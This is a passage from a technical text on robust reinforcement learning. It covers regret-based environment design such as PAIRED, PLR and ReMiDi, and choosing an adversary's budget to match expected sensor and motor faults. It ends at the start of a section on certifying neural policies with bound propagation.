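4. A reinforcement learning algorithm updates the networks. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise the estimate and the protagonist learns to lower it.

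If the adversary builds an impossible maze, both agents get no reward and the estimate is 0. The estimate is also higher for mazes only slightly beyond the protagonist's ability. Reaching the goal at step M, with a limit of T steps, gives a reward of 1 − 0.9M/T, so with T = 250 a maze that takes 25 steps gives 0.91 and one that takes 200 steps gives 0.28. Among mazes the protagonist fails to solve, the adversary therefore gains most from the easiest one that the antagonist can solve. Once the protagonist masters such mazes, the adversary has to build harder ones.

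Under the equilibrium theorem, this procedure ends in a minimax-regret policy when the three strategies form a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist also play their best joint reply to the protagonist. The two then count as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist, with regret as the payoff, so the result follows from the minimax theorem for such games.

The adversary and antagonist must reply jointly because, without this requirement, a Nash equilibrium can leave the protagonist with regret. Suppose the protagonist and the antagonist always take the road, and the adversary always closes the ledge. The antagonist would lose by trying the closed ledge, and the adversary would gain nothing by opening it while both agents stay on the road. No player can gain by changing strategy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Its estimated regret is 0, although the protagonist's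 true regret on the open level is 5. If the adversary opened the ledge and the antagonist took it at the same time, the two would gain 5. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist on every level, which guarantees little if the antagonist is weak.

Their experiments also support this. In some versions, whichever agent was currently doing best became the antagonist, which makes it harder for the adversary and antagonist to coordinate. These versions produced less complex mazes than PAIRED, and their agents did worse on unfamiliar mazes.

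### Tests on mazes and on a hopping robot

To compare objectives, Dennis and colleagues trained agents that saw only a 5 × 5 patch of the maze. One group trained with PAIRED, another on random mazes, and a third against the same kind of adversary but with no antagonist, so the adversary simply minimised the agent's return. Only PAIRED kept producing mazes with longer paths to the goal, and only agents trained with PAIRED learned to solve them.

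They then tested the agents on hand-drawn mazes, with 10 attempts for each of five training runs. On easy layouts, all three methods mostly succeeded. On two difficult mazes, the PAIRED agents did clearly better than the others but still failed in most attempts. They reached the goal in a labyrinth in 40% of attempts, compared with 10% for agents trained against the return-minimising adversary and 0% for those trained on random mazes. In the other difficult maze, the figures were 18%, 0% and 0%.

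How the adversary builds a maze can matter as much as its objective. When one variant went through all 169 cells in order and chose what to put in each, the longest paths the agents learned to solve averaged about 2 steps instead of about 15. Dennis and colleagues suspect that this variant, before training, makes mostly impossible mazes, where neither agent scores, so the adversary gets no signal to improve. Regret penalises impossible mazes only relative to solvable ones, so the adversary has to find some solvable mazes before it can learn to avoid impossible ones.

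A test on the simulated hopper compares the two objectives under a disturbance much like an action attack. The "level" is a sequence of extra torques on the robot's joints, one set per time step. The adversary observes the time but not the robot's state, and PAIRED applies the same torques to the protagonist and the antagonist. The limit on the torques rose from a tenth of the robot's own strength to its full strength over the first 300 rounds, then stayed there for the rest of training.

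At full strength, the return-minimising adversary reduced the robot's return to zero, and it stayed there. The PAIRED adversary also made the task harder but kept it feasible, because torques that defeat both agents produce no regret. When the experimenters later changed the robot's mass and friction, the PAIRED policies performed better. The experimenters deliberately left the return-minimising adversary too strong, whereas Pinto and colleagues and Tessler and colleagues limit theirs. The comparison therefore shows that an adversary's strength matters less when the adversary is trained on regret, but it does not show whether PAIRED would beat a return-minimising adversary with a well-chosen limit.

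### Generating levels or selecting them

PAIRED is hard to train because the adversary may make dozens of choices before it gets a single score, and the two agents it depends on keep changing. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes two common failures. In mazes, the adversary often settles on a narrow set of designs too early. In a car-racing game, the protagonist can fall permanently behind the antagonist. After the adversary found tracks that only the antagonist drove well, its tracks became simpler, because even simple ones produced a gap between the two agents' performance. After 5 million steps, the protagonist still could not drive tracks that the antagonist drove easily, even though both had trained on the same tracks with the same algorithm.

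They propose adding a bonus for varied choices to address the first failure, and having the protagonist imitate the antagonist to address the second. With changes like these, PAIRED matched or beat the best methods of the time on both tasks.

Selecting levels is simpler than learning to build them. Prioritized level replay (PLR) generates random levels, scores each by its estimated regret, and keeps the highest-scoring ones in a store for further training. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, showed that the method improves if the agent does not learn from the random levels at all and uses them only to fill the store. If a share p of the training levels comes from a regret-maximising selector and the rest are random, they prove that at equilibrium the policy's worst regret is within

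2(1 − p)(B⁺ − B⁻)

of the smallest possible, where B⁺ and B⁻ are the highest and lowest values any policy can have on any level. At p = 1/2 this equals the whole range of values, so the bound is empty. At p = 1 the policy is a minimax-regret policy.

In the car-racing game, this "robust PLR" did better than the original PLR on 20 tracks copied from Formula One circuits, although it learned from only half as much driving. In mazes, both versions of PLR did better after 250 million steps than PAIRED did after 3 billion. Adding a store of levels to PAIRED improved its racing results, but they were still worse than those from training on random tracks.

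A selector can only choose among the levels that the random generator produces. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, show this limitation by adding a key and a locked door to the maze. In most random mazes the agent can walk around the door, so it seldom has to learn to use the key. Useful levels become rarer as the maze gets larger.

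Their answer is a learned generator that builds each part of the maze only when the agent first sees it. The program can then score the generator on the agent's next few steps, instead of once for the whole maze, and the generator spends no effort on parts the agent never visits. On ordinary 13 × 13 mazes, the method performed about as well as selection. It did better on mazes with keys and doors, and the gap widened on 17 × 17 and 21 × 21 mazes. Training took about four times as long, so selection remains the sensible choice for small environments.

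### Estimating regret without a rival

PLR has no antagonist, so it needs another estimate of regret. Two formulas dominated until recently. Positive value loss (PVL) uses the critic's error at each step, δₖ = rₖ + γV(oₖ₊₁) − V(oₖ), which is positive when a step turns out better than the critic expected. For a run of T steps,

PVL = (1/T) Σₜ max(0, Σₖ (γλ)^(k−t) δₖ),

where the inner sum runs over the steps from t onwards and λ, between 0 and 1, controls how quickly later errors fade. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares the critic with R_max, the highest return the agent has ever had on the level:

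MaxMC = (1/T) Σₜ (R_max − V(oₜ)).

PVL is high when the agent does better than expected, although it is meant to measure how badly the agent is doing. MaxMC works only if the agent has already had at least one good run on the level.

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) checked MaxMC and PVL on 2,500 levels of a robot navigation task, spread evenly across success rates from 0 to 100%. MaxMC rose slightly with the success rate, so it tended to prioritise levels the agent had mastered. PVL was so noisy that it gave many solved levels high priority. The likely cause is the critic, which estimates a level's value from a few distance readings.

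One proposed method chooses levels by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate on the level. Learnability is 0 if the agent always fails or always succeeds, and highest at p = 0.5. The method tests the agent on thousands of random levels, keeps the most learnable ones, and trains the agent on a mixture of these and new random levels. It beat the existing selection methods on the hardest solvable levels in every single-agent task tested. The 2026 paper *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* adopted the same score.

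Learnability gives up the minimax-regret guarantee. If success gives a reward of 1, a solvable level with p = 0.1 has a regret of 0.9 but a learnability of only 0.09, while a level with p = 0.5 has a regret of 0.5 and a learnability of 0.25. The regret adversary would therefore pick the first level, and the learnability rule would pick the second. Rutherford and colleagues also tried exact regret, which they could compute by sampling only solvable levels, and it did as well as learnability. The same score did badly when impossible levels were included because, without information about which levels were solvable, it counted every failure as regret. Regret therefore seems to be a sound objective that is poorly estimated.

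Another way to estimate true regret more closely is to train a new policy on each level and measure its performance, as the earlier method FARR does. *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that each estimate requires a full training run, so a fixed amount of compute covers few levels. The new policy may also fail on hard levels, which makes the estimated regret too small.

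Mead and colleagues get a better estimate of regret from the run itself. Suppose the critic estimates the agent's chance of success at 0.3 at the start of a maze. The agent then reaches a place rated 0.7, takes a wrong turn and fails. If the environment is deterministic and the critic's estimates are accurate, a better policy could have reached the same place and averaged a return of 0.7, so the regret is at least 0.4 (ignoring discounting). Their estimate, maximised negative advantage (MNA), averages such comparisons over the run. Unlike MaxMC, it does not need a successful run to detect a missed opportunity.

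A critic that overestimates returns can make it look as if the agent could have done better on an impossible level, so the method sets the score to 0 for any level the agent has never solved. This also excludes solvable levels until the agent first solves them. MNA still improved every selection method Mead and colleagues tested it with, though no single score has been best everywhere. In the mazes with keys, PLR did extremely poorly with PVL or MaxMC but was the best of the selection methods with MNA. Learnability also did poorly there, which they attribute to its using only the outcome of each run.

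### When regret cannot fall any further

Exact regret also has a problem, which Beukman, Coward and colleagues call regret stagnation in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024). In their example, some levels are T-shaped corridors where the goal is on the left or the right and the agent cannot see which. The correct turn gives a reward of 1 and the wrong turn gives −1. The agent can only guess, so its regret is 1 however long it trains. The other levels are ordinary mazes with a maximum reward of 0.9, so their regret cannot exceed 0.9. An adversary that maximises regret will present T-shaped corridors forever, and the agent may never learn to solve a maze even though its policy is a minimax-regret policy.

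The closed ledge works the same way. If the agent cannot see the closure, its maximum regret is at least 4.77. If the agent sometimes starts instead at a different, recognisable fork where a wrong turn reduces its return by 4, the adversary still gains more from the ledge. The agent therefore gets no practice at the second fork and may take the wrong turn there every time.

This cannot happen if one policy is optimal on every level. *SPADE* (2026) applies regret to agents that solve reasoning tasks. It assumes that such a policy exists and proves that regret is then 0 on every environment at any Nash equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

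For other cases, Beukman and colleagues propose solving a series of games, starting with the ordinary minimax-regret game. After each game, the agent's behaviour stays fixed in every situation that can arise on the levels the adversary used, and a new adversary must choose from the remaining levels, until none remain. They prove that the maximum regret over all levels stays at its minimum and that no round raises the worst regret on the levels still to come. In the example with two forks, the agent first settles on taking the ledge with probability 1/22. The adversary must then use the second fork, where the agent learns the right turn.

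The ReMiDi algorithm approximates this by filling several stores of levels in turn. In one game, the policy had to pick the one correct lever out of 64. The adversary could hide the answer, and rewards were ten times larger when it did. When the answer was hidden, robust PLR and ReMiDi both guessed correctly about once in 64 tries. When the answer was visible, ReMiDi always picked the right lever, while robust PLR, which had almost never trained on such levels, failed.

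In a further test with disturbed actions, the adversary rescaled the commands to a walking robot on some levels. On others, the robot had to guess an arbitrary action for a large reward or penalty. The table shows the average return when the robot later walked with no disturbance.

| Body | Robust PLR | Return-minimising adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 | −49 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −19 | −16 | 321 |
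| Hopper | 67 | 86 | 193 |
| Walker | 126 | 148 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues built these tasks to provoke stagnation, and they note that it has rarely caused trouble in the usual benchmarks. One reason is that poor estimates of regret accidentally spread training over more levels, so stagnation may become more common as the estimates improve. ReMiDi also requires information about which situations can arise on each level, and this is hard to work out in a realistic simulator.

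### Whether training reaches the equilibrium

The minimax regret guarantees so far hold only at equilibrium, and nothing ensures that training reaches it. The agent's behaviour determines which levels come next, and those levels change the agent. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (2026) points out that the agent's learning problem therefore keeps changing. In PAIRED, the adversary is also a neural network, and no known theory guarantees that a game between two such networks converges.

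Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, obtained the first convergence guarantee by simplifying the adversary. It no longer builds anything. It assigns a probability yᵢ to each level i on a finite list, and the two players solve

min over π of max over y of Σ yᵢ Regretᵢ(π) + c · H(y),

where H(y) = −Σ yᵢ log yᵢ is the entropy of y, which is larger when the probabilities are more even, and c is a positive weight. For a fixed agent, the entropy term gives the adversary a single best reply that gradient steps can find. The adversary uses a much larger step size than the agent, so it stays close to that reply while the agent changes slowly.

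The theorem guarantees that at some point in training the agent has a policy that no small change would noticeably improve against the adversary's best reply. This is weaker than minimax regret because the policy may be only locally optimal and need not be the last one that training produces. Halving the tolerance can also require up to 16 times as many updates. The entropy term also changes the solution. On the closed ledge with c = 1, it would lower the probability that the agent takes the ledge from 0.045 to 0.018 and raise the agent's maximum regret from 4.77 to 4.91.

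The version that Monette and colleagues test also departs from the theory, because it keeps replacing levels on the list and trains with PPO. In simple mazes, where they could compute exact regret, it was clearly the most reliable method on the hardest solvable levels. On more varied grid tasks, it beat earlier methods only when it scored levels by learnability instead of regret, which the guarantee does not cover.

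### The equilibria side by side

Environment design differs from the other formulations mainly in timing. The adversary usually commits to a level before the run, so the agent can learn about the level during the run. The table shows how this affects the equilibrium, using exact values for the games rather than results from trained neural networks.

| | PR-MDP | NR-MDP | SA-MDP | Environment design with regret |
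|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the adversary controls, and when | An action that replaces the agent's with probability α, at every step | An action blended into the agent's with weight α, at every step | The observation, within B(s), at every step | The level, usually before the run |
| What it sees | The true state and the agent's policy | The true state and the agent's policy, but not the action the agent has just drawn | The true state and the agent's policy | The agent's policy; in PAIRED, only the unfinished level and past regret estimates |
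| Whether a value exists | Yes, from every state | Yes, if both players may randomize | A best worst-case value exists for a given starting distribution, but there may be no equilibrium from every state | Yes, for finitely many levels and deterministic policies, if both players may randomize over them |
| Whether the agent needs randomness | No | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes, if it cannot tell levels apart |
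| Whether the agent needs memory | No | No | Often helps | Often helps, to work out which level it is on |
| What the guarantee presupposes | The real fault is a replacement of this kind, with probability at most α | The real fault is a blend of this kind, and does not react to the agent's random choice | The real error stays within B(s), and runs start as assumed | The real environment is among the permitted levels, the regret is exact, and in PAIRED the adversary and antagonist reply jointly |

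## Matching the adversary and its strength to a foreseen fault

A policy's worst-case value applies to a real fault only if the adversary could have produced that fault. A designer who expects particular faults can check this before training:

1. List the faults, with the likely size and duration of each.
2. Write each fault as a change to the action, the observation, the dynamics or the layout.
3. Check that the adversary can reproduce the fault. In every state and for every command, it needs a permitted choice that leads to the same reward and the same next states.
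4. Make the budget large enough for the largest fault on the list, and little larger.

### Eight common faults

In the table, s is the state and a is a command between −1 and 1.

| Fault | Written as a change | Closest adversary | What this adversary can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor bias | Observation: the agent sees s + c, with c constant | State-adversarial, with ε at least the size of c | Nothing, though it also prepares the agent for erratic errors that a biased sensor never makes |
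| Delay | Observation: the agent sees the state from k steps ago | State-adversarial, with ε at least the distance the state can move in k steps | Delays during unusually fast motion |
| Weak motor | Action: the environment executes g · a, with g below 1 | NR-MDP, with α at least (1 − g)/2 | A motor that also responds late |
| Push | Dynamics: a brief extra force | PR-MDP if the motors could cause the same motion, otherwise an adversary with its own forces | In the PR-MDP, pushes that last many steps |
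| Payload | Dynamics: the same command produces less acceleration | NR-MDP | A change in the body's balance |
| Slippery ground | Dynamics: less grip at the feet or wheels | Forces at the points of contact, or friction as a parameter of the level | Slips in places where the adversary has no force to apply |
| New map | Layout | Environment-generating, rewarded for regret | Features that the generator cannot build |
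| Malicious input | Observation: false data chosen to do harm | State-adversarial | Changes larger than ε or of another kind |

Sensor delay is also an observation error, though less obviously than bias. If a joint turns at 2 radians per second and its sensor reports 0.02 seconds late, the reading is wrong by 0.04 radians, so ε must be at least 0.04. The error depends on where the joint was earlier, whereas the adversary in an SA-MDP chooses its perturbation from the current state alone. This makes no difference for a memoryless policy, because the adversary then faces an ordinary MDP, in which using past states can't improve its attack. Delayed commands are harder to cover. If the agent reverses its command from −1 to 1 and the motor executes the old command for one more step, the NR-MDP adversary needs full control of the action to reproduce the result.

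For malicious input, no measurement can determine ε, because a real attacker need not respect any fixed limit.

### Working through a change of mass

Suppose a simulated body has mass m = 1 and a command u between −1 and 1 gives it an acceleration of u/m. In the NR-MDP with α = 0.1, the environment executes 0.9u + 0.1b, where b is the adversary's action.

A real body that is 20% heavier accelerates at u/1.2, or about 0.83u. The adversary can reproduce this acceleration by choosing b = −0.67u, which is within its range for every command u. With the same α, it can match bodies up to 25% heavier.

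A body that is 20% lighter accelerates at 1.25u. To imitate this, the adversary would need b = 3.5u, which is within its range only when |u| is at most about 0.29. For larger commands, the real body responds more strongly than anything the agent experienced in training. Raising α to 0.5 extends the limit only to 0.67, and at full command no α is large enough, because a blend of two commands between −1 and 1 never exceeds 1.

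The designer can avoid this problem by simulating the lightest body expected. To cover masses from 0.8 to 1.2, the designer sets the simulated mass to 0.8. The heaviest real body is then 1.5 times as heavy as the simulated one, which requires an α of 1/6, or about 0.17.

The same calculation works for any fault that turns a command u into an effective command u′. The NR-MDP adversary can reproduce it if

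α ≥ (u − u′)/(1 + u) when u′ is below u, and α ≥ (u′ − u)/(1 − u) when u′ is above u.

Faults that occur together can require a larger α than either does alone. Covering a motor that delivers 90% of its normal force requires α = 0.05, and covering a body 20% heavier requires about 0.083. Together, these faults reduce the acceleration to 0.75u, which requires 0.125, so an α of 0.1 covers either fault alone but not both at once.

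The PR-MDP cannot reproduce the heavier body exactly, because it executes most commands in full, while the heavier body accelerates less than intended on every step. Over many short steps, the PR-MDP can come close. An adversary that reverses the command on one step in twelve produces the same average acceleration as the extra 20% of mass.

There are some forces that neither model can reproduce. For example, a gust of wind can tip a pole hinged on top of a cart whose only motor drives the cart. The motor can also tip the pole, but only by accelerating the cart in a fixed proportion to the tipping, so no α lets the adversary imitate the gust. The designer has to add a separate force to the simulator, as Pinto and colleagues do.

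### From a false observation to a loss of control

False observations do harm by changing the agent's actions, so action-robust training sometimes covers them too. Suppose that in some state the policy chooses actions with probabilities p(a), and a false observation changes these to q(a). The PR-MDP adversary can produce the same result if it has replacement probabilities r(a) such that

(1 − α) p(a) + α r(a) = q(a) for every action a.

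Because r(a) cannot be negative, q(a) must be at least (1 − α) p(a). The condition is therefore

α ≥ 1 − min over a of q(a)/p(a),

where the minimum covers the actions that the policy might have taken on the true observation.

If the probabilities of two actions change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4), the first action keeps three quarters of its probability, so α must be at least 0.25. The opposite change, from (0.6, 0.4) to (0.8, 0.2), halves the probability of the second action, so α must be at least 0.5. If a deterministic policy switches to a different action, the probability of the original action falls to zero, so the PR-MDP covers the error only at α = 1.

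When the condition holds in every state and for every permitted false observation, the policy's worst-case value in the PR-MDP is also a lower bound on its value under those observations. But many trained policies fail this condition. A Gaussian policy requires α = 1 if its mean action shifts at all, because q(a)/p(a) falls toward 0 for extreme actions on one side. The NR-MDP formula is more useful for a deterministic policy with continuous commands. There, α must be about 0.07 to cover a false observation that lowers the command from 0.5 to 0.4, and 0.2 to cover one that raises it to 0.6.

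The conversion does not work in reverse, because a false observation can only trigger actions that the policy takes on some other observation. A state adversary therefore cannot affect a policy that ignores its observations, but a faulty motor can still make that policy fail.

Ying, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk*, connect the two kinds of fault through bounds on the lost value. Let D_P be the largest total variation between the original and changed transition probabilities, and D_π the largest total variation between the agent's action probabilities on true and false observations. Let V̂ be the gap between the policy's value in its best state and in its worst. With rewards between −1 and 1,

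loss from changed transitions ≤ 2γ/(1 − γ) · D_P · V̂,

loss from false observations ≤ γ/(1 − γ) · D_π · V̂ + 2/(1 − γ) · D_π.

Both bounds contain V̂ because both kinds of fault can send the agent to worse states. False observations also change the reward of the current action, which accounts for the extra term.

With γ = 0.99, the bound for false observations is (99V̂ + 200) · D_π. V̂ can be as large as 200, which gives 20,000 · D_π, about the same as the bound of Zhang and colleagues. If the policy can recover from any state, so that V̂ is only 20, the bound falls to 2,180 · D_π. This is still loose, because the change from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.6, 0.4) has a total variation of 0.2, which gives a bound of 436, while no policy can lose more than 200.

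Total variation is the same in both directions, whereas the required α was 0.25 one way and 0.5 the other. Total variation also stays small when a Gaussian policy's average action shifts slightly, so these bounds still apply where the PR-MDP condition requires full control. When the PR-MDP condition can be met, it is more informative because the designer can calculate the worst-case value itself.

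Ying and colleagues also use their result to train policies. Their method maximises the average return while keeping the average over the worst runs above a threshold. In MuJoCo tests, it made policies more robust to both changed dynamics and false observations. The method is attractive when the designer cannot predict which part will fail, but it provides no budget to compare with a measured fault.

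### Setting the budget from measurements

For the NR-MDP, the designer can record commanded and delivered actions on the real machine, apply the formula to each pair and use the largest α that results. For the PR-MDP, α is a probability per time step, so it depends on how often the controller acts. A robot that acts 100 times a second and loses one command a minute has an α of 1/6,000, whereas at α = 0.1 the adversary would interrupt it about ten times a second.

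Each sensor may need its own ε. If the position error is 1% of the position's normal variation and the speed error is 10% of the speed's, a common ε of 0.1 on scaled observations would overstate the position error tenfold. Errors in calculated quantities can also be large. If software computes speed from successive positions, each wrong by up to 1 millimetre, the speed can be wrong by 0.2 metres per second at 100 readings a second. An agent that keeps a belief about its true state also needs ε, though Venkatesh and colleagues accept an upper bound on it.

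If the fault is an inaccurate simulator, there may be no single component to measure. Viano and colleagues suggest running a safe policy in both the simulator and the real environment and estimating how far the transitions differ. The difference in the policy's value also gives a lower bound on the mismatch. Suppose γ = 0.99, V̂ = 50 and the policy's value is 20 lower in reality. By the bound for changed transitions, D_P is then at least 20/(198 · 50), or about 0.002. Since the PR-MDP's α cannot be smaller than D_P, this rules out any α below 0.002, but the α needed could be much larger.

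In their experiments, Viano and colleagues chose the adversary's share more directly, by training policies in the simulator with eight values from 0 to 10% and picking the value that did best in the target environment. This requires some access to that environment but no training there. They found that the best share also depends on choices such as the number of updates each player gets, so α describes the fault but is also partly a training setting.

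Published values of α, the adversary's strength, are a poor guide to setting it for a new machine. Tessler and colleagues tried five values from 0.01 to 0.2 on the simulated hopper. The PR-MDP did best between 0.1 and 0.15, while the NR-MDP showed no clear pattern, and its results could change radically with slight changes to the training settings.

A simpler way to prepare a policy for a motor fault is to vary the motor's strength at random during training. Venkataraman and Seiler (2018), in *Recovering Robustness in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a small unstable system whose controller received a single noisy measurement. Reinforcement learning found a controller that performed only about 8% worse than the optimum, but a motor just over 1% stronger would have made the system unstable. They then multiplied the training commands by 1 + δ, with δ drawn at random between −b and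 b. As they raised b to 0.4, the controllers tolerated larger errors in motor strength but performed worse.

Increasing the random forces on the system made the optimal controller more fragile. These forces do not depend on the command, but an error in the motor's strength grows with the command and feeds back into the system. A designer who expects a weak motor should therefore vary the motor's strength instead of just adding noise. Random variation can also cover a lighter body at full command, which the NR-MDP cannot. A body 20% lighter has the same effect as δ = 0.25. However, this training optimises average performance over the values of δ, so it gives no worst-case guarantee.

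### Signs that the budget is wrong

In the two-route problem, suppose the environment reverses the agent's turn on the ledge in 2% of runs. The ledge is then worth 7.8, but a designer who trains with α = 0.1 gets a policy that takes the road, which is worth 5. If the true rate is 10% and the designer trains with α = 0.02, the policy takes the ledge, which is now worth −1, instead of the road. Underestimating the rate therefore loses 6 and overestimating it loses 2.8, but the relative size of these losses depends on the payoffs.

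If the adversary is so strong that the task becomes unsolvable, the agent's return stays near its starting level, or the agent learns to act the same way whatever it observes. Poor training can have the same effects, so the designer can freeze the adversary and train a new policy against it. If that policy also fails, the adversary's budget is probably too large.

To check whether the adversary is too weak, the designer can replay the listed faults on the trained policy. If a fault lowers the return more than the trained adversary does, either the adversary cannot reproduce that fault within its budget or training failed to find the adversary's most harmful strategy. The designer can use the NR-MDP formula, or a similar calculation for the other adversaries, to determine which.

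### Faults that last

A fault's duration can matter as much as its size. In the PR-MDP, the adversary takes over independently at each step with probability α. With α = 0.1, the probability that it controls ten given steps in a row is one in ten billion. A policy trained this way almost never experiences a ten-step push, even if such pushes fill a tenth of the robot's working time. The designer could let each takeover last several steps, provided the state includes the time remaining in the takeover.

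Adversaries that act at every step have the opposite problem, because they can change direction too freely. Liang, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations*, give the example of a wind that blows hard to the southeast at one step and to the northwest at the next. Preparing for such a wind may make a policy too cautious. They keep the usual limit on each perturbation pₜ and add a limit on how fast it can change:

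‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

They usually set ε̄ to ε/5, so the adversary needs ten steps to go from a full push in one direction to a full push in the other. If ε̄ is 2ε or more, the extra limit has no effect.

This limit removes some of the adversary's options, so it cannot make the worst possible adversary stronger. A trained adversary can still become stronger in practice, because it has fewer strategies to search. A steady push in one direction can also upset a robot's balance more than alternating pushes. Liang and colleagues found that agents trained with WocaR, the method that estimates worst-case values from ordinary experience, stayed upright under the usual attacks but tended to fall to one side under steady ones.

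One method keeps a growing collection of agent policies and adversaries. In each round, it computes an equilibrium mixture over the collection, trains a new agent against the mixture of adversaries and a new adversary against the mixture of agents, and adds both to the collection. This stops the agent from adapting only to the latest adversary. In tests on continuous-control tasks, the method was more robust than earlier ones to both steady and rapidly changing perturbations.

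Some faults grow. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, let the limit on change itself increase:

ε̄ₜ = ε̄ₜ₋₁ + κ‖pₜ₋₁‖,

where κ is between 0 and 1. The larger the perturbation already is, the faster it can change. Their agents must also keep a safety cost below a threshold, and a critic estimates the highest cost that false observations could cause. Part of the defence makes the rewards harder to predict, so that an attacker cannot learn from them. That part is relevant to malicious input, but a drifting sensor does not learn from rewards.

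### A budget that adapts to the state

How much harm a perturbation does depends on where the agent is. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Schott, Gherbi and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a narrow bridge. On open ground, an adversary can hide almost everything from the agent and still leave it time to recover, but on the bridge the same attack makes crossing practically impossible. If another route is only slightly worse, the agent should learn to avoid the bridge, but if there is no other route, it learns nothing from an attack at full strength.

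Their adversary must leave a fixed share ρ of the reward at stake within reach (they call this share α). For each state and action, let Q₀ be the best achievable value without an attack and Q_min the best achievable value under the strongest attack. An attack is permitted if an agent that has adapted to it can still achieve at least

Q_min + ρ (Q₀ − Q_min).

On the ledge in the two-route problem, Q₀ is 10, and Q_min is −100 if the adversary can reverse every turn. With ρ = 0.6, the adversary must leave the agent a value of at least −34. The road still has a higher value, so the agent takes it. In general, if the adversary attacks to the permitted limit, the agent prefers the safer action when its advantage under the strongest attack is more than ρ/(1 − ρ) times its disadvantage without an attack. The road's advantage is 105 and its disadvantage is 5, so the agent returns to the ledge only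 when ρ exceeds 21/22.

Neural networks cannot compute these values exactly, so Schott and colleagues estimate them. A standard gradient attack gives the direction of the perturbation, and a critic predicts the return for each possible size. The program finds the largest size that preserves the required share for a slightly older copy of the agent. It then draws the actual size at random, usually below that limit but occasionally above it.

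The tests used the half-cheetah with false observations and started from a trained SAC agent. Agents trained at one fixed attack size were robust mainly at that size, while training at random sizes gave broader protection. The adaptive method with ρ = 0.6 did better than both at every attack size tested and had a higher return without attacks. The evidence comes from one simulated body with three training runs per setting and does not yet cover attacks on the dynamics.

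An adaptive budget may produce a better policy, but a real sensor does not become more accurate when a robot steps onto a bridge, so the designer still has to test that policy with the full measured error in every state. A budget can also vary for physical reasons. Tessler and colleagues mention that α could depend on the state, which would suit a wheel that slips more on wet ground.

### How much sensor error a finished policy tolerates

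When a policy already exists and nobody knows how inaccurate its sensors will become, the algorithm of Kraske and colleagues can find the largest observation error that keeps the loss of value within a chosen limit. The designer must supply a model of the environment.

The error δ is the largest amount by which the probability of any observation may differ from its probability in the model. For each candidate δ, the algorithm computes the policy's worst-case value. Increasing δ never raises that value, so the algorithm can repeatedly halve the interval that contains the answer.

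Suppose a sensor in the two-route problem confuses the ledges 1% of the time and the agent trusts it. The ledge is then worth 10 − 110 · 0.01 = 8.9. If the designer accepts any value down to the road's value of 5, the error rate can rise to 1/22, or about 4.5%. The tolerance is the difference between this limit and the original 1%, or about 0.035.

The next table lists the tolerances Kraske and colleagues found for three standard test problems when the error can depend on the history of the run.

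| Problem | 5% loss of value | 25% loss | 85% loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger (listen, then choose the door without a tiger) | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.047 |
| Baby (decide when to feed a baby from its crying) | 0.027 | 0.141 | 0.498 |
| RockSample (examine rocks from a distance and collect the good ones) | 0.141 | 0.706 | 1 |

In the tiger problem, changing the observation probabilities by less than five percentage points can remove most of the policy's value. In RockSample, even the worst permitted error reduces the value by only about 35%, so the tolerance reaches its maximum of 1. An accuracy that is sufficient for one task can therefore be far too low for another.

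Two policies with the same nominal performance can also differ greatly in how much measurement error they tolerate. In a factory example, one policy relied on a 99% accurate inspection machine, and another was designed for a machine with about 90% accuracy. Each passed roughly one faulty part in a hundred on its own machine. The policy designed for the less accurate machine tolerated much more measurement error, unless the designer was willing to let about half of the faulty parts through.

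Assuming that errors can vary with the history slightly underestimates the tolerance to a fixed fault. In a small rover problem with a permitted loss of 10%, the tolerance was 0.101 for varying errors and 0.108 for fixed ones. However, the tolerance for varying errors is often the only one that is practical to compute. That calculation took about half an hour on a problem with 1.5 million combined states, while the calculation for fixed errors ran out of memory on a version of the tiger problem with only 14 states.

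The method considers only observations that have a nonzero probability in the original model. If the designer models a sensor as perfect, the algorithm has no errors to test, so it returns a tolerance of 1 however fragile the policy is. The model therefore needs to give at least a small probability to every error that could occur in use.

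## Certifying a trained policy

Kraske and colleagues can calculate how much sensor error a policy tolerates because they have a complete model of the environment and a policy small enough to analyse. This is rarely possible for neural networks in realistic simulators. A designer can still look for a certificate, which is a proved lower bound on the policy's behaviour or return under every perturbation within a budget. Unlike the result of a single attack, this bound also covers attacks within the budget that nobody has invented yet.

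An action certificate guarantees that the agent's choice in a particular state cannot change. A return certificate guarantees that the return of a whole run stays above some level, even if individual actions change. A guarantee for unseen environments is based on a sample of environments, so it holds only with a stated confidence.

### Bounding the output of a network

For an agent that takes the action with the highest Q value, an action certificate requires a proof that the same action keeps the highest Q value for every observation in B(s). B(s) contains too many observations to check one by one, so bound propagation tracks the whole range of permitted observations through the network, layer by layer.

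As an example, take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

h₁ = max(0, 2x − 0.5) and h₂ = max(0, 1 − x).

The Q value of going left is h₁ + h₂, and the Q value of going right is always 0.8. The true position is 0.5 and the observation can be wrong by up to 0.1, so the observed position x is between 0.4 and 0.6. Then h₁ is between 0.3 and 0.7, and h₂ is between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding these bounds puts the Q value of going left between 0.7 and 1.3. Interval bound propagation, the simplest method, cannot certify that the agent goes left, because the lower bound of 0.7 is less than 0.8.

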